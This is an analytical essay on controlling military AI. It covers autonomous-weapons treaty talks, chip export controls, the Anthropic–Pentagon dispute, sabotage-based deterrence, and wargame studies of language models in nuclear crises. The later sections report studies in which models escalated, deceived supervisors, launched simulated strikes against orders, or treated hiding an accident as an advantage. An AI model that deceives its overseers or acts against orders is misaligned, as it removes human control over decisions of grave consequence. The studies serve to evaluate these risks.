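Most proposals on autonomous weapons would ban the most dangerous ones and regulate the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those whose effects a user cannot predict and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The rules for other weapons would typically limit what they may attack, where and for how long. A system that defends a warship by shooting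 down incoming missiles could therefore remain legal.

The central worry is that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of a treaty think these general rules leave too much room for argument about how they apply to a machine. Opponents think the existing law is enough and that a ban might outlaw weapons that would comply with it better than soldiers do.

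The nuclear powers disagree about whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty. Russia has consistently opposed one, arguing that existing law covers the subject. The United States also opposes binding rules. It supported the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in December 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against the next one, which passed by 164 votes to 6. China was one of seven states that abstained. India, which had argued that a treaty would be premature, voted against the 2023 resolution but neither voted against the 2025 one nor abstained. Britain has seen no need for a treaty, France favours banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, and Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013.

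In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal weapons that work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and develop by themselves in ways people do not expect. The ban would do little, because no competent army would want such a weapon and almost everything armies are developing has an off switch and would remain legal. The proposal is therefore open to the same criticism as the nuclear pledge.

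A more demanding ban would be hard to keep for the same reason submarine rules were. If states agreed that an operator must approve every strike, the enemy could protect its vehicles by jamming the radio link between the operator and the drone. An army would then lose the drone unless it broke the rule and let the software finish the attack. Once both sides were jamming, each would have a strong reason to stop asking for approval. A complete ban on one type of weapon would avoid this pressure, because armies would not have the weapon in stock when war began. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software, if states fear swarms of drones that hunt people. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but it now looks unrealistic because armies in Ukraine rely so heavily on these drones.

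### Voluntary rules

The American alternative to a treaty was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department announced it in February 2023 and published the final version that November. It contains ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training against automation bias, testing for clearly defined uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China, Russia or India.

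The February draft of the declaration included the nuclear wording that Washington, London and Paris had used in 2022, but the final version left it out. This made it easier for states without nuclear weapons to treat the declaration as their own, but removed the most specific limit in the text. The remaining text describes how a careful military should develop AI and does not prohibit any weapon. The declaration therefore resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 more than the laser ban.

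A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has tried to bring a wider group together. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which mentioned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a set of 20 principles. The United States and China did not sign.

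Some of the governments behind the fall from 61 to 35 may have objected to the wording or to signing another document, rather than to human control itself. The absence of the two leading military AI powers matters more than the total. Voluntary principles can still help countries that import their weapons to write contracts and train officers, but they can restrain competition between nuclear powers only if those powers take part.

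### The decision in Geneva

Formal negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty to which states added the laser ban. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of the year. In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

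The conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings had to be cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure. Ukraine, which is fighting with many partly autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

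On 21 November, the member states agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group may also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

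Both reactions are reasonable. The states had been collecting elements for an agreement, and now they have told the experts to write one. But they have only postponed the question that divided them until 2028, when the United States and Russia will still be able to refuse. Agreement may also be harder by then, because the Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to be working about a year before the experts are due to finish, and governments find it harder to give up weapons that their forces already use.

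Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did. The CCW's rules on mines had failed to protect civilians, and in 1995 only 14 states supported a complete ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty, and 122 signed it in 1997. By 2022 its members had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

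The mine ban treaty is a better model for humanitarian aims than for restraint between nuclear powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine. Several countries near Russia have since moved to leave. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still make some of them disreputable, and arms companies might not want to build a weapon that most of their customers had banned. Even without joining the mine treaty, the United States promised in 2014 to use anti-personnel mines only on the Korean Peninsula. But a treaty without the three powers would leave each of them as worried about the others as before.

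### What "human control" leaves open

Jiang worries that two governments could mean different things by human control. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to destroy missile launchers in an area of 100 square kilometres over two hours. The commander could require an operator to approve each strike, let the drones attack unless an operator stops them, or approve the mission and leave the rest to the software. A person makes a decision in all three cases, so a government could describe any of them as human control.

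Even in the third case, the mission could pass under Directive 3000.09 if senior officials thought approving the area and the type of target showed "appropriate" judgment. It would not be "unacceptable" under China's 2022 description as long as someone could recall the drones. It would satisfy Bessent's rule for major operations because a person launched it. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ask how predictable the drones were and whether they were really hunting the launchers' crews.

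Requiring an operator to approve each strike does not ensure human control either, because an operator who has to approve 80 strikes in two hours has only 90 seconds for each. A definition of human control would therefore have to cover how much time the operator gets, what he can see apart from the software's recommendation, and whether he can refuse without having to justify himself. It would still leave open whether operators actually catch mistakes.

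This example also involves both the nuclear pledge and the rules for conventional weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a drone could not easily distinguish between the two. If the software attacked a nuclear-armed launcher, the United States would have kept its promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a general would have launched the operation, but nobody would have decided to attack China's nuclear forces. The two governments could close this gap by promising that a named officer will approve every strike on a missile launcher that might be nuclear. They could do this without agreeing on a general definition of human control.

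## Limits through chips, suppliers and the threat of sabotage

A promise about missile launchers requires governments to agree, but some strategists would rather limit what a military can obtain, with or without its government's consent. A state can deny its rival advanced chips, an AI company can bar its own country's armed forces from certain uses of its models, and a state can threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI project.

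A company's terms of use restrict particular military uses, while chip controls and threats of sabotage mainly slow the training of ever more capable general AI models, which can do many kinds of civilian and military work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that scholars of war have mostly studied "narrow" AI built for specific tasks, but the fear that one country could achieve lasting dominance concerns general systems. A measure can work well against narrow AI and hardly affect general AI, or the reverse.

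### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It argued that China was using such technology to speed up military decisions and improve autonomous weapons. The rules cover civilian buyers too, because a civilian company could easily pass chips on to the military.

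The department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. Since 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have required a licence.

In January 2026 the department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began to consider applications case by case. The new policy covered chips scoring below 21,000, which excluded Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, keep shipments to China below half of what they sold to American customers, and show that the buyer would not use the chips for military purposes. In November, VOA still described high-end chips as restricted, with some sales of the H200 allowed under licence.

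Export controls on chips can make it hard for a military to train a very large general model, but they are unlikely to stop it from training specialised software that needs only a few chips. Training a very large general model might take 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, that would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. Training software to recognise vehicles in satellite images might take 10²¹ operations, which eight of the same chips could do in less than four days.

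*Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. After the export controls began, Reuters found tenders showing that Chinese military bodies and universities were still buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which the US government had already blacklisted, bought six in May 2023. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

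None of this shows that the PLA has delayed or cancelled a weapon because it lacked chips. Yuan's judgment that China is rapidly closing the gap in military AI suggests that any effect has been modest, although China might be closing it faster without the controls.

The evidence that export controls delay China is stronger for general AI than for military AI. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Chinese factories also cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

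Critics reply that the controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. This is probably true, but Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the controls began in 2022. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to sell, so freer American exports would not necessarily stop China from replacing American chips with its own. The controls on chipmaking equipment are more valuable than those on chips because they slow this shift, which the chip controls encourage.

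Chip controls have also had a mixed effect on diplomacy, straining relations without preventing modest agreements. When the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths within two weeks, and the two governments needed a summit to settle the matter. But the Geneva talks on AI, the Lima statement on nuclear decisions and the 2026 incident channel all came about while chip controls were in force.

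The time that a lead in chips provides is valuable only if a government uses it. The United States could have traded part of its lead by offering China chips in return for limits on military AI. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, he asked for 25 per cent of the revenue instead.

### Terms of use that bar military applications

The companies that own the leading American models can write limits into their contracts. These limits restrain an army only if the army honours them or the company can enforce them, and only if no other company offers a similar model without them.

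Earlier attempts mostly failed on the last two points. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the system through which Central Command later used Claude. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence barred military use. Anyone could download the model, so Meta had no practical way to stop them.

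The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented case, because two federal courts examined it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists many facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

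In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on the GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

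Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

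Amodei refused on 26 February, while acknowledging that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing business with it. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. A court in California struck down one designation, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

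| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
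| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording explains much of the split. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court decided a supplier can "manipulate" its product without bad intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought that the company's actions determined whether the law applied, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

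The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. In California, the undisputed evidence was that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter an installed model, and that each new model went through security tests before use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court nevertheless thought it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could in theory supply updates. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic could make the next version of Claude less willing to help even though it could not switch Claude off during a battle.

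The record is less clear about a comment that an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor during a military operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. The appeals court cited a dispute over the operation as a reason for the Pentagon's uncertainty. The California court noted that Michael had not identified any attempt to stop that use, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

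Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems and contracts, but the ruling does not bar it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

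Michael maintained his position on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans go well beyond the two restrictions in the California record, and he may have been describing different terms.

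### Can suppliers restrain only one side?

The main objection to supplier restraint is that an army cannot plan around a model whose maker decides which lawful missions it may support. Thayer (2026), a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on.

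One answer to Thayer's concern about reliability is that the Pentagon can test a model, read its terms and choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. But if the Pentagon can switch suppliers, one company can do little to restrain an army. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

Companies could achieve more by refusing together, but the appeals court's ruling makes that riskier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that contractors would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A company that sells mostly to civilians might accept losing military contracts, but would find it harder to accept losing customers who also work for the Pentagon.

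Chinese developers have even less freedom. China's intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that publicly refused the PLA would run a serious risk. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also publish models that the PLA can download without permission. American restrictions could therefore limit only American forces.

Whether a supplier's refusal creates a disadvantage depends on the reason for it. If Amodei was right that Claude could not reliably run lethal autonomous weapons, American forces lost little by not using it for them, even if Chinese forces went ahead with similar systems. If a model works well in such weapons, a refusal would give up an advantage, and Beijing would have no need to respond with restraint of its own. Supplier restraint is therefore more useful for preventing rushed deployment than for limiting a mature weapon. A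 law that applied to every supplier would work better, because the government could offer to keep it in return for a similar Chinese rule. The government cannot make that offer with Anthropic's terms of use, particularly after punishing the company for them.

### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the boldest proposal in this group. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect AI far more capable than people to give its owner so much power that rivals will not let one state acquire it alone. A state that tries should expect the others to sabotage its project, first through spying and covert interference and then, if necessary, through open attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM),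 after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' situation.

For the threat to deter anyone without causing a war, four conditions need to hold:

1. **Visible projects.** Each state can tell when a rival has a dangerous project and roughly how far along it is.
2. **A shared threshold.** Both sides know which step would lead to sabotage.
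3. **Reliable means.** Sabotage would set the project back long enough to matter, even if the target had prepared for it.
4. **No nuclear retaliation.** The target would accept the loss, or answer it in some limited way.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025) disputed the first condition in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre but not a better training method inside it, so a state might miss a breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. Rendall and his co-authors similarly noted that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are frequently wrong. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) argued that large projects leak information and that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge.

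David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, feared that states would wait too long to act. He wanted limits that applied well before superintelligence was close. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasized AI research that runs without people, with each generation of systems building the next. This makes the threshold for acting clearer but leaves the basic threat unchanged. The threshold may still be hard to apply because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering, so a rival would have to judge when people had stopped contributing enough.

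Past sabotage of nuclear programmes offers some evidence about the third condition. The Stuxnet malware damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) showed that Iraq started a secret weapons programme after Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981. AI developers could similarly respond to sabotage by hiding projects or spreading them over more sites. They can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with a reactor.

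Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first nuclear test in October 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. The defence analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary that comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first at something that is not an attack.

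A small calculation shows why the fourth condition is so difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate how supporters of a race see it. Two states that both hold back get 3 units each, and a state that races alone gets 4 while its rival gets 0. They warn against putting weight on the exact numbers, but the structure is useful. Suppose sabotage would bring the state that was left behind back to 3, but might start a nuclear war, worth −50. If the chance of war is w, sabotage is better than doing nothing when:

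3(1 − w) − 50w > 0

The state should therefore act only if the chance of war, w, is below about 6 per cent, and a rival that knows this may not believe the threat. If the state fears permanent domination and values being left behind at −20 instead of 0, it would accept a chance of war of up to 43 per cent. As leaders become more frightened, the threat becomes more believable and war becomes more likely.

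Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, particularly if states cannot credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others, but they think carefully designed deterrence might be preferable to racing. Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest argument is similarly that if states would attack a rival seeking dominance anyway, discussing the threshold for attack in advance is safer than discovering it in a crisis. This is a good reason to discuss thresholds but a weaker reason to prepare sabotage, because preparation means getting into a rival's networks in peacetime. Defenders who found the intruders might think they were looking for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

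The threat would also fall mainly on the leading country, currently the United States. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. An American government that accepted MAIM would therefore give China a veto over its most ambitious projects, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing AI dominance.

### General development and military use

Even if all training of larger models stopped, armies would keep the models they have, including those that American forces used against Iran, and could still use cheap drones with simple recognition software. If both governments strictly limited AI in targeting, each might still fear that the other would gain a decisive lead from its next general model.

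The two problems are becoming harder to separate, because Hegseth wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. Under that schedule, a delay in general development would also delay some military systems, and Beijing has reason to see each new American model as a future military one. Washington could reduce that fear without slowing its companies by requiring the military to test models for longer after their public release before using them in weapons or targeting.

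## Does military AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?

If hastily fielded AI could turn a crisis into a war, testing a model for longer before using it in weapons is worth the delay. Supporters of agreed limits generally think such AI could. They also think a state that gives up a dangerous use of AI becomes a little safer even if its rival cheats, so it has less to fear from a broken promise than opponents of early restraint suppose. Those who would seek an advantage first think faster forces and better information deter a rival from starting a conflict. Advocates of hotlines expect accidents but believe leaders can contain them.

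Researchers have not yet observed a nuclear crisis between two great powers with today's language models advising both sides, so they use substitutes. Some have language models play national leaders, some run wargames with officers, and some study what governments did after losing a drone. These methods measure different things, and the results of each are easy to overstate.

### Early experiments with language models

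In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of fictional countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

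In *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked models to answer for simulated teams. People and models agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive. They were also poor at imitating people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so a staff using such a model to predict a particular foreign leader would learn little about him.

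Models have improved a great deal since then, but Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which better reasoning did not make them more careful. Xu's team tested 12 newer models and found that some deceived their supervisors or launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

### Payne's 21 simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a scholar of strategy at King's College London, describes the most detailed experiment of this kind. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

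In every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value, but the models saw only the descriptions. These are some of the higher ones:

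| Value | Option | What the side does |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Strikes a military target with a tactical weapon |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Makes several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets cities and demands surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance |
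| 1,000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacks the capital and other cities |

The models used nuclear weapons in between 81 and 95 per cent of the games. Press accounts often give the figure as 95 per cent, and Payne writes that 95 per cent "saw tactical nuclear use", but he counted all 20 games in which at least one side chose an option worth 450 or more. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could count even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three games qualified on threats alone, which gives the lower figure of 81 per cent.

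Even the lower figure is very high, but it mostly reflects tactical strikes. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once, when Gemini attacked on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing moves rated 725 and 950. Payne had programmed the simulation with a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps higher.

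Claude reached 450 or more in 86 per cent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Their most conciliatory move was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents backed down, choosing a lower option next time, after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included signals as well as threats and strikes.

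### What a deadline changed

Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines.

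If the appearances were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3 times in 1,000. But Payne gave the crises with deadlines different stories from the crises without them. The deadline stories included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, which could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

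His deadlines also differ from the short decision times that worry strategists. They set a known final turn but did not require the models to think any faster. Because nothing would come after that turn, a losing side gained nothing from patience. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tends to break down near a known final round for the same reason. The result is therefore a better warning about a leader who thinks he is about to lose everything than about one who has ten minutes to interpret a radar report.

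Deadlines also led the models to misjudge each other. In two games, shortly before GPT-5.2 launched its largest attack, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down. In one of them, Gemini had noted that repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted restraint. An adviser that reasoned this way would have falsely reassured a president.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

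Each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, and the loser had no further turn to retaliate. Payne's rules therefore removed deterrence where it mattered most, except when both sides chose all-out war at once.

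The instructions also discouraged restraint. Before Gemini deliberately attacked cities, its briefing had included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another scenario, the models were told they would lose their allies if they backed down. Given these instructions and the scoring, it is not very surprising that no model made a concession, although Payne finds the result alarming.

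The best reply to this criticism is that the same instructions led to very different games. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. Given the briefing about an imminent attack, Claude first pulled its forces back because the intelligence was only moderately reliable. The choice of model clearly affected the outcome, though it is hard to say by how much from 21 games.

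In Payne's study, only the side that suffered an accident knew what had happened. It could have told its opponent in a public statement, but some models' reasoning treated silence as an advantage. GPT-5.2's reasoning described one accident as opening a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A government that took this view would have a reason not to use a hotline to explain an accident.

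### The same model in a different test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and Scale AI asked models for single decisions instead of simulating whole crises. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and added sentences to some scenarios to raise the pressure. They ran each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

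In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal. The model can advise Washington to avoid escalation, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In the version Jensen and colleagues print, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat.

Across the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. Recommendations of actual use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, but it reached the level of nuclear use or above in every one of Payne's deadline games. A government that relied on only one of these tests when buying a model would miss much of how it behaves in a crisis.

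When Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched in this way most often, on 42 per cent of prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike raised DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on most of the other models.

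The country being advised mattered more. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in policy rather than bias, because some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Pakistan, which does so to deter a conventional attack, came second at 20 per cent. But an American analyst who asked such a model what North Korea would do might get an exaggerated answer and prepare for an attack that was not coming.

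The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so nobody can tell from it whether 8 or 23 per cent is high. Experienced officers might have threatened nuclear use just as often in the same scenarios. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as asking for more information or sending a private message.

### Would a model advise a government to sign?

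Jensen and colleagues also wrote 25 scenarios about arms control. In one, a nuclear power must decide whether to join a treaty banning nuclear tests. The models advised against cooperating in 41 to 72 per cent of answers, depending on the model. When they were advising the United States, Russia or China, the average was between 60 and 65 per cent.

A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its support for arms control. Claude never recommended using a nuclear weapon, but it advised against cooperation on arms control in 54 per cent of answers. When the scenario was about a state without nuclear weapons, every model advised against building them in at least about 99 per cent of answers.

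The format exaggerates the models' high refusal rates for arms control. The models could only accept or reject an agreement, and every prompt included a local official's opinion. In the test-ban example, the official warned that rivals might gain an advantage. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, much as governments usually do when they respond to a draft treaty.

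Compared with models from 2024, the newer ones explain their choices better, keep track of an opponent's reputation and bluff more skilfully, but they are not reliably more restrained. Their answers still depend on wording. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

No government has proposed letting a language model run a nuclear crisis, so these results matter mainly for the advice and assessments that models prepare for officials. None of the experiments shows how often officials would follow that advice.

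### Officers in wargames

The players in human wargames are more like real decision-makers, but researchers can run only a few games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a game in which China confronts the United States and its allies in a future East Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems and could decide how much freedom to give them.

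The players used these settings to send messages. Giving a system more autonomy showed resolve, because it left less opportunity to hold back later. At one point, systems set to act on their own caused inadvertent escalation by responding with force to an event that nobody had foreseen, although the people in charge did not want to use force.

One game can show that such a sequence is possible and help planners spot it, but it cannot establish how likely the sequence is, and the designers had decided in advance how the imaginary machines would behave. The signalling is perhaps the more useful finding, because the players came up with it themselves. A later survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), with British members of parliament and members of the public, similarly found that an automated nuclear threat could be more credible than one that left the decision to people.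 Leaders in a crisis may therefore be tempted to give up control because the danger of doing so makes their threats more believable.

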